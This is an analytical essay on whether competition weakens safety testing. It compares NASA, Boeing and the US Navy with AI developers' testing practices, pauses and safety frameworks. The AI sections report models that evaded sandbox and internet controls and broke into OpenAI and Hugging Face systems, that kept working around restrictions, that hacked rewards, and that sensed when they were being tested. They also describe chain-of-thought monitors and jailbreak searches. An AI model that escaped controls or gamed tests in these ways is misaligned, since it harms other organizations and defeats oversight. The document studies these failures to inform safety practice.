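Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he couldn't. The change made the engineers' task much harder, because their data suggested danger but didn't prove that a leak would occur.

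The participants had better evidence than they realized against launching Challenger, whose joints were at about 31°F. They compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage, and those had flown in both warm and cool weather. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". One of those managers denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. The Commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA, such as the White House, had pressed for the launch.

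The design review and the handling of dissent both failed. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected, and the Presidential Commission noted with surprise that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The launch director later said he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit. His statement is weaker evidence because he made it after the accident, but Hardy had said before the launch that he would respect a refusal from Thiokol. The engineers could probably have stopped the flight if their own managers had supported them.

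### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger because she thought managers had broken rules to meet a schedule. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how she changed her mind after reading the original records. Vaughan argues in her 1998 article, *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct.

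Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. The shuttle was a new kind of vehicle, so they expected some damage. After each case they looked for a cause, made a repair or a calculation, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next flight often returned without damage. Each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one, and the amount of damage they accepted gradually grew.

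She thinks two other conditions sustained this belief. First, engineers and managers had absorbed NASA's concern with cost and schedule so thoroughly that it affected their judgment before they consciously weighed anything. Second, people outside the booster team knew only what the team told them. The shuttle had about 60 million parts, so senior reviewers could not recheck the analysis of each one.

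Vaughan and the Commission agree that schedule pressure mattered and that important information did not reach the top, but they disagree about whether managers broke the rules. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, told the Commission that Marshall had to report critical problems to him. Mulloy replied that his team had resolved the issue and that the launch broke no formal limit, so he did not have to report it. Vaughan sides with Mulloy on the rules. Her position has some support in the Commission's finding that no system had required every level of management to consider launch constraints and waivers.

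The disagreement matters because it affects the remedy. The threat of punishment might deter managers who knowingly gamble with a crew's lives, but it would do little to deter those who sincerely believe the risk is acceptable. Those managers would need someone outside their group to question that belief.

Vaughan's account explains the years of gradual acceptance better than a story of reckless managers, but it fits less well with the people who never accepted the damage as normal. Marshall engineers had objected since 1977, and by late 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint. By the night of the teleconference, however, all but one of Thiokol's engineers had also come to expect the boosters to survive, though with more damage to the O-rings, according to Vaughan.

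### Columbia and the space-station date

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, foam insulation fell from its fuel tank and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke apart during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on roughly one flight in ten. Three months before Columbia's launch, a piece had gouged the insulation on a booster. Managers approved the next flight partly because foam had never caused a disaster, and they wrongly stated that the design of that part of the tank had not changed.

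NASA had a deadline of 19 February 2004 to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. It had no rival, since Russia was now its main partner on the station. NASA had promised the White House and Congress that it could control the station's costs and schedule, and its managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline artificial and thought it had influenced the decision to keep flying after the earlier foam loss.

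The deadline explains less about what happened once Columbia was in orbit. Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided, but managers did not pursue the requests. The managers saw foam damage as something to repair after landing. Taking pictures would have taken little time. On a flight in 1988, NASA had asked the crew to inspect similar damage with a camera on the shuttle's robot arm. Normalization of deviance seems to explain the refusal better, although managers also had reason to worry that a serious foam problem would delay later flights.

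The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found many of the same organizational faults that were found after Challenger. The report is not entirely independent support for Vaughan, because she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) acknowledges.

### Boeing's race with Airbus

The Boeing 737 MAX came out of a commercial race between Boeing and Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with new engines that would use about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft at the time. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing quickly promised the airline a 737 with new engines and formally launched the MAX that August.

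The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers, but in 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the tail about four times as far. MCAS now depended on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

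Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the fault and react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020. Boeing still kept the assumption, which made the failure of a single sensor look less dangerous in its safety analysis.

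Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's 737 pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In 2016 a Boeing technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and its officials who set training requirements did not know how powerful the system had become. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

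On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing 189 people. The FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157. Its pilots knew about MCAS by then and followed part of the emergency procedure, so describing MCAS in the manual would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

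The House committee obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure from the company, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey was not limited to the MAX, and it does not show that competition with Airbus caused the pressure.

Competition with Airbus probably explains why Boeing modified an old design instead of starting again, and why it hurried. The committee thought the rivalry had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the schedule. It is less clear whether competition caused the limits on training. Airlines with large 737 fleets would have wanted to avoid retraining their pilots even without a rival from Airbus, but the A320neo made it riskier for Boeing to disappoint them.

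MCAS's reliance on a single sensor is hardest to blame on the race. An earlier version of MCAS, on a Boeing military tanker, compared two sensors, and every MAX already carried two. The Airbus A320neo came from the same competition and used three, but Airbus had an advantage because it was ahead and its aircraft needed fewer changes to fit the new engines.

The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion and kept the MAX out of American passenger service for over a year and a half. More caution would have served Boeing's commercial interests, but that incentive did not protect passengers because its managers did not expect the crashes.

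### How Naval Reactors worked

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, known as Naval Reactors, from the late 1940s until 1982. Its first submarine, Nautilus, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955, more than three years before the first Soviet nuclear submarine did. The Navy was competing with the Soviet Union throughout this period, though it usually had the lead.

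Rickover was in a hurry too. His engineers built a test reactor in Idaho while a shipyard was building Nautilus around a nearly identical one. In 1953, his engineers planned to end a full-power test after a day, but he made them continue for about four days to simulate an Atlantic crossing, despite mounting equipment problems. Naval Reactors therefore developed the reactor and built the submarine concurrently and took some risks, but it tested on land before it sent a crew to sea.

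In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst on Nautilus at the dock. Investigators found that the shipyard had installed a weaker type of pipe than the design required. They could not tell which other pipes were the wrong type, so Rickover had workers replace all the suspect piping, which delayed the submarine by months. When NASA and Thiokol found burned O-rings, they instead calculated how much burning they could accept.

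Rickover had unusual power to impose such delays. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the reactor program, so neither could easily overrule him. His engineers had final authority over reactor design, and shipbuilders could not depart from it without their approval. He also kept representatives at shipyards and laboratories who reported to him rather than to the local manager. Captains wrote to him about problems with their reactors.

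Rickover also controlled training. He personally interviewed officers before admitting them to the program. They then spent about six months in classrooms and six more operating a reactor on land. Outside examiners later tested crews on their ships, and a crew that failed could lose permission to run its reactor.

The Navy reports no reactor accident on its ships in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. Outsiders cannot fully check this because much of the record is secret, but a meltdown or a large release of radiation would be hard to hide for decades. Rickover's success depended partly on strong support in Congress and a large budget. He was also a domineering manager, and a less capable person with the same power might have suppressed good objections.

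### K-19 and the same missile race

The Soviet submarine K-19 was built in the same naval race, but with weaker safety practice. It was the Soviet Union's first nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles and was meant to help counter the American Polaris submarines. Several workers died in accidents while building it, and it joined the fleet in late 1960 with many defects.

K-19 was in the North Atlantic on 4 July 1961 when a pipe in the cooling system of one of its reactors leaked. The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat, and the designers had not installed a backup cooling system. Men entered the reactor compartment to weld together a new water supply. They brought the temperature down, but eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks.

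Investigators disagreed about why the pipe had failed. A welder may have been careless, or a test ashore may have accidentally put the cooling system under twice its permitted pressure. Either error could have happened without a race. The fleet also sent K-19 to sea without backup cooling. This is stronger evidence of poor safety practice, because another Soviet submarine, K-8, had lost coolant nine months before K-19 did, and its crew had also had to improvise. Soviet designers added emergency cooling after the K-19 accident.

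The Americans hurried their missile submarines at least as much. To save time, the Navy took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two and inserted a section for missiles. It became the George Washington, which made the first patrol with the hurried W47 warheads. Naval Reactors still kept its authority over the power plant, and the George Washington served for more than two decades without a reactor accident.

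### Thresher, SUBSAFE and Scorpion

Strong rules for the reactor did not protect the rest of USS Thresher, a submarine that sank during a deep-diving test off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. A Navy court of inquiry thought a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room and caused an electrical failure that shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the flow.

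Before the dive, the shipyard had used ultrasound to check 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints, which are sealed with melted metal. About 14% were below standard. The shipyard did not test the rest, apparently because workers would have had to remove insulation and delay the ship. If so, schedule pressure clearly reduced testing. The Navy wanted faster, deeper-diving submarines because of the Soviet fleet, but there is little evidence that a Soviet submarine determined this ship's completion date.

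Some later analysts think an electrical failure came first and no large pipe burst. Naval Reactors still bears some responsibility, because its procedures made restarting a reactor after a shutdown slow, and Thresher needed power to climb. It later introduced a faster procedure. Rickover told Congress that the problem was wider than any single part, and that in pursuing advances the Navy might have "forsaken the fundamentals of good engineering".

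The Navy responded in 1963 by creating the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress after the Columbia accident, describes the program's history and operation. SUBSAFE covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and those it needs to recover from flooding. For each part, the builder must have records of the material, the work and the tests. A missing record counts as a defect, even if the part looks sound. The program manager can waive a requirement only if separate technical and safety officials agree. Auditors check the shipyards, and the Navy must maintain each submarine's certification throughout its life.

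SUBSAFE work took time during the Cold War. The Navy restricted how deep older submarines could dive until shipyards corrected them, and it lacked the shipyard capacity to do this quickly. USS Scorpion received a shortened overhaul in 1967 that left out much of the SUBSAFE work, partly because the Navy wanted to keep submarines at sea. Scorpion sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men on board.

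Operational demands in a military rivalry did weaken a safety step on Scorpion, but whether skipping certification contributed to the deaths is unknown because nobody has established why it sank. The leading theories include a torpedo accident and a battery explosion, and the missing work might not have prevented either.

The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one, Scorpion, since then. As of 2003 it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine because of a safety or maintenance problem, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. Better materials and navigation also made submarines safer, so SUBSAFE does not account for all of the improvement. But the Navy kept SUBSAFE in force through more than 25 years of competition with the Soviet fleet.

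### What mattered besides a rival

The clearest difference is whether someone who was not responsible for the schedule had both the power and the knowledge to refuse. Naval Reactors had its own engineers, and SUBSAFE gave technical officials a veto. At NASA, the safety offices created after the Apollo fire were funded by the programs they oversaw, and the reforms after Challenger did not fully change this. The FAA could legally refuse to certify the MAX, but it relied on Boeing's employees for much of the work and did not understand MCAS well enough to object.

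NASA knew about the Navy's methods before it lost Columbia. Its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), from an exchange with the Navy, came out four weeks before Columbia's launch and listed the Navy's way of organizing compliance checks among the practices to adopt. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* described independent control over technical requirements and waivers as a feature of safer organizations.

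The programs also differed in what they required people to prove. A shipyard had to produce evidence that a submarine met SUBSAFE's requirements, while Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that Challenger would fail. Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, despite a test that contradicted this. When a program goes ahead despite doubts about safety, schedule pressure can do harm without anyone openly canceling a test.

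However, independent authority may result partly from having time and money. Naval Reactors usually led its rival, and a program that is ahead can tolerate delays more easily. A lead was not essential, since the Soviet Union kept crews off Zond while it was losing the race around the Moon. But Rickover's budget and long tenure would be hard to reproduce in a company that might lose its customers within a year.

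Thresher offers the closest comparison, because its reactor and seawater pipes were built under the same rivalry and deadline. Naval Reactors controlled the quality of the reactor, while the shipyard could stop testing the pipes. The comparison is still only suggestive, because the two systems were very different and the cause of the sinking is disputed.

Challenger and Columbia show that safety practice can fail without a strategic rival, and Naval Reactors shows that it can hold up in a long rivalry. These cases can't show how often either happens, or whether race pressure makes failure more likely on average, because investigators studied the shuttle and the MAX for their accidents and the Navy for its good record.

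## Has competition shortened safety testing at AI developers?

AI developers compete as directly as Boeing and Airbus, but they release new products in months rather than years. Reports that they rush safety tests date back to 2024 and mostly concern OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Testers' accounts of having too little time are fairly convincing, but the reason for the rush is less certain. In 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic stopped some of their work for safety reasons, which would be unexpected if competition alone drove their decisions.

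### From six months to days

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, the safety team had little time to test the model, and the company sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests took place. "We basically failed at the process," one insider said. OpenAI wrote in an account of its safety practices that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o's risks. Both accounts could be true if the experts worked on early versions and staff rushed the final tests. The announcement date is only circumstantial evidence that OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google.

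In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some tests had to fit into less than a week. Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and they discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. When OpenAI released its o3 model later in April 2025, METR, an independent group that tests frontier models, said it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

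The Financial Times also reported two problems besides the length of testing. OpenAI had committed to testing how dangerous a determined user could make its models, for example in helping with biological weapons, by fine-tuning them, which means giving them extra training. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for a newer model. OpenAI also ran tests on checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model still in training, and a former employee called this bad practice.

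OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automated tests had made the work faster and the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This reasonably answers the complaint about short testing times, but it answers the complaint about fine-tuning less well, because automation doesn't explain why OpenAI left out a test it had promised.

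The newspaper's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. But a person familiar with the testing of o3 told the newspaper that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". That would be schedule pressure from customers, although a company with no competitors could more easily make customers wait.

GPT-4 offers a rough comparison from before the race, because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, three months before the success of ChatGPT set off the commercial competition. However, OpenAI spent part of the time before its release on further training to make it behave better, and the first model of a new kind needs more exploration than later ones. Competition probably reduced testing at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, but by less than the fall from six months to a few days suggests.

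### What a number of days measures

The number of days a developer spends on safety testing doesn't measure how much testing it does. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 in June 2026, as a limited preview that the US government had requested. By then, according to OpenAI, it had used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different subjects. This search would have taken a single chip about 80 years, but 4,200 chips could have finished it in a week.

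The number of days available for testing matters more for work that people cannot easily speed up, such as noticing something odd, designing a test for it, and correcting and retesting the model. It also matters to outside testers, who can start only when the company gives them access.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one such test. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received the model on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. One of its benchmarks measures whether a model will help someone evade the safety screening that DNA suppliers use. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full public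 safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

The 18 days from access to final report were enough to find a serious flaw, correct it and check the correction. SecureBio could work this fast because it had already built the benchmark and had results from earlier models for comparison. Eighteen days might not have been enough to find a danger that nobody had a test for.

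OpenAI ran into such a danger with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, reports that when some staff began using the model, it often kept trying to get around restrictions until it succeeded, whereas earlier models usually gave up. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem because OpenAI had designed them for models that did shorter tasks.

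OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, and then restored limited access. OpenAI paused access because of the failures, and neither a rival nor a deadline seems to have played a part. Running the old tests for more days would probably not have helped, because each one was too short to draw out the behavior.

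Another problem is that models are increasingly aware of being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that a model that only matches its predecessor's scores may be less safe. If that is right, a developer could test its models for as long as before and still learn less each year.

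### Models released before their safety reports

Developers usually describe their tests in a system card, a safety report they publish with a model. In 2025 several models came out without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in late August.

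A company may finish its tests on time and write them up later, so a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late. But until the card is published, millions of people can use a model without anyone outside the company being able to check how it was tested. Competition is a plausible cause of the delay, because a company can gain users by launching early but not by publishing a card early. Google and OpenAI gave other reasons, but both depended on labels that the companies chose themselves.

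OpenAI was more punctual with its main models in late 2026, publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the days the models were released. Within a week of publishing the Astra card, it had rewritten parts of the section on alignment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developers intend, to explain the limits of the tests. On 22 September it replaced some of the card's health scores because staff had set up the original test wrongly. Making these corrections openly was better than making them silently, but they suggest that a few more days of checking before the launch would have been useful.

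OpenAI covered its next launches by extending the same system card. In September it added appendices for two smaller GPT-6 models and an agent product, and on 26 October it covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With five launches in eleven weeks, the company had little time to treat each as an entirely new system. Extending a card may be sensible when a new model is closely related to a tested one, as long as somebody checks that it is.

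### Outside testers and the version they test

Outside groups tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models in 2026, but the companies decided which groups got access. OpenAI reported evaluations of GPT-6 Astra by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behavior in models, and by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to Anthropic, METR tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could automate AI research and agreed with the company that the model remained well below the level of human engineers. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that METR's tests of that model also supported the company's judgment that the risk of it automating AI research was low.

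Outside testers can also lose access to models before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although it had tested Mythos 5. In Anthropic's own simulations, the new model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The change in access removed an outside check on this apparent improvement, but the reason for it is unclear, so it is not good evidence of race pressure.

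It is hard to tell whether testers had the same model that the public received. The versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested shared one underlying model and differed only in their safeguards, which made them closer to the final product than the early checkpoints that drew complaints in 2025. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off the cybersecurity safeguards. Its results, published two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2, therefore measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed, rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it. A careful assessment needs tests with the safeguards on and tests with them off.

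Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners (Anthropic describes both in a single card). After the launch, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts and passed others to a weaker model, DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The safeguards worked as intended, but they also prevented outsiders from checking the company's claims about the underlying model.

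A model's name may not identify its version. In August 2026 OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 into ChatGPT while its coding tool still ran the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update does distinguish the two by month and report on the new version separately.

The evidence on Google and xAI is thinner. In November 2025, Google named AISI and Apollo Research among the groups that had tested Gemini 3 Pro early or assessed it independently. The same month, xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1 on the day it launched the model, which was an improvement on its handling of Grok 4. Both examples are about a year old, and neither establishes how long the companies test their models now. The better documented companies also differ in how much they reveal. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, complains that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot that Anthropic's contain.

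### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. The danger arose during the test, as it did in Apollo 1's practice countdown.

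OpenAI ran the full test, using models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have to measure the most they could do. It did not protect the test well enough to make up for the missing safeguards. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. These monitors covered many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not these evaluations. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

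In late May an internal team had also noticed a model reaching the internet without permission and communicating through a channel it was not supposed to use. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant these warning signs were. Staff repaired the affected service and restarted the cybersecurity tests within days, and the models soon found another way out.

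The quick restart could be a sign of schedule pressure, but OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival in its account. The company blames gaps in monitoring, weak rules about when to escalate concerns, and training that had rewarded models for cheating. It had an interest in leaving out competition as a cause, so the omission doesn't show that competition played no part. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, also investigated, but they focused on why the models misbehaved.

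Other developers had similar trouble that summer. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Meta disclosed that a model in development had broken into another organization's system after an outside testing company made a mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story republished by Rep. Lieu's office. One company's habits alone cannot explain these incidents. The published accounts fit either a race among all three companies or a jump in the models' abilities that caught them all unprepared.

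### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI responded to the incident by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the work resume piece by piece under tighter controls.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI therefore expanded its testing and stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security standards.

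Eleven days later, OpenAI described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs gave better evidence that the resulting model would behave well. That larger run was still on hold on 26 August.

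OpenAI's two-week pause in training is best attributed to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. The company's own announcement says that the two together made work on the new safeguards more urgent. Company officials did tell reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which calls the pause the first time that OpenAI had paused development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) similarly reports that the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening.

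OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If a group of models keeps 1,000 chips busy, the monitors need about 200 more. The figure varies a lot between tasks and is not a fifth of the company's total computing power, but the monitoring still takes chips that OpenAI could have used to move faster. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

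OpenAI also added a test at an earlier stage. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations that could block its internal deployment, and then go through a period of restricted use, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. This is the opposite of what the Financial Times described in 2025, and it addresses a risk that tests before public release come too late to catch.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its warning about the model's cyber abilities and 16 days after it announced the two-week halt. It planned to give its most advanced cyber abilities only to a group of testers at first. Outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed without knowing the original launch date. Four weeks is a short time to build and check a new set of safeguards, though OpenAI had begun some of the work in July.

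### Anthropic's freezes and restricted releases

Anthropic slowed parts of its work several times in 2026, and the earliest cases came before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to show signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without really doing the task). Staff restarted from a checkpoint made before the behavior appeared.

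Anthropic had a larger problem in the spring. Reinforcement learning takes place in "environments", which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairing them.

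This account from Anthropic is some of the clearest evidence that speed weakened a safety check at an AI developer. The company does not say why it was in such a hurry. Competition could explain it, but so could the wish to use its growing supply of computing power. Anthropic imposed the freeze in response to its own quality problems, without being forced to by an outside rule or public incident.

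Anthropic later tested how much damage bad training environments could do by training a large model on 80 real ones that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a high score. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment exaggerates the danger of ordinary lapses because every environment was bad, but it links failures in reviewing environments to a more dangerous model.

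Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defenses, partly because Mythos Preview was valuable enough to attract well-equipped attackers. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Anthropic has not said whether this delayed a pretraining run. Most teams had met their security targets by early summer, but the effort had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside groups.

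Anthropic looked for cases like the July incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own, so OpenAI's disclosure helped a rival find a fault. Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. The company told Axios that the purpose was to add real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Incidents prompted these pauses, which temporarily reduced both testing and training.

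Anthropic has also limited who can use its strongest models. In April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview could find thousands of unpatched security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it kept the model from the general public. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares this with OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic made the decision because of the danger it saw in the model's abilities, not because of an incident or a competitor. Anthropic probably gave up some sales, although an exclusive model can also be good publicity.

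A restricted release slows the spread of a dangerous ability more than it slows the race, because the company can still use the model to write code and do research. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August, Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it planned to use only internally. Keeping such a model private reduces the risk that customers will misuse it, but the model could still misbehave inside the company.

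### Slowing down beside a rival

The companies' public statements did not always reflect what they were doing. When OpenAI announced its two-week halt, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called it the second of the leading labs to do so. A company has a reason to play down its own pauses whether it wants to look fast or to look safer than its rival.

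Neither company stopped altogether. Both spoke of "pacing". Anthropic distinguished a company's own choice of safety over speed from an industry-wide arrangement, which would need governments and a way to verify compliance, and called for such an arrangement "as soon as possible". This suggests that its leaders still felt race pressure and doubted that one company's restraint would be enough, as Gan's model of three competing labs predicts.

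The pauses of summer 2026 are good evidence that a developer can stop some of its work for weeks despite competition, but weaker evidence that it could stop for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic had their incidents at about the same time and slowed down together, so neither fell far behind the other. They also paused after their models had entered other organizations' systems, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend to customers and governments.

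## What do AI developers' safety rules say about rivals?

An AI developer's safety framework is the closest counterpart to a rocket program's design review. It sets out what evidence staff need before the next step and who approves that step. Several developers' frameworks allow them to lower their safeguards, or to go ahead despite the danger, if a competitor is less careful. This makes race pressure easier to document in AI development than in most of the older programs.

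### Who can stop a release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff experts write a Risk Report on the company's models, their safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether work can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors.

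These reports appear every three to six months rather than before each release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only by its own staff, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks, so employees may already be using the model before the analysis comes out. An outside review is required only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model above a certain level of ability and omits important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release.

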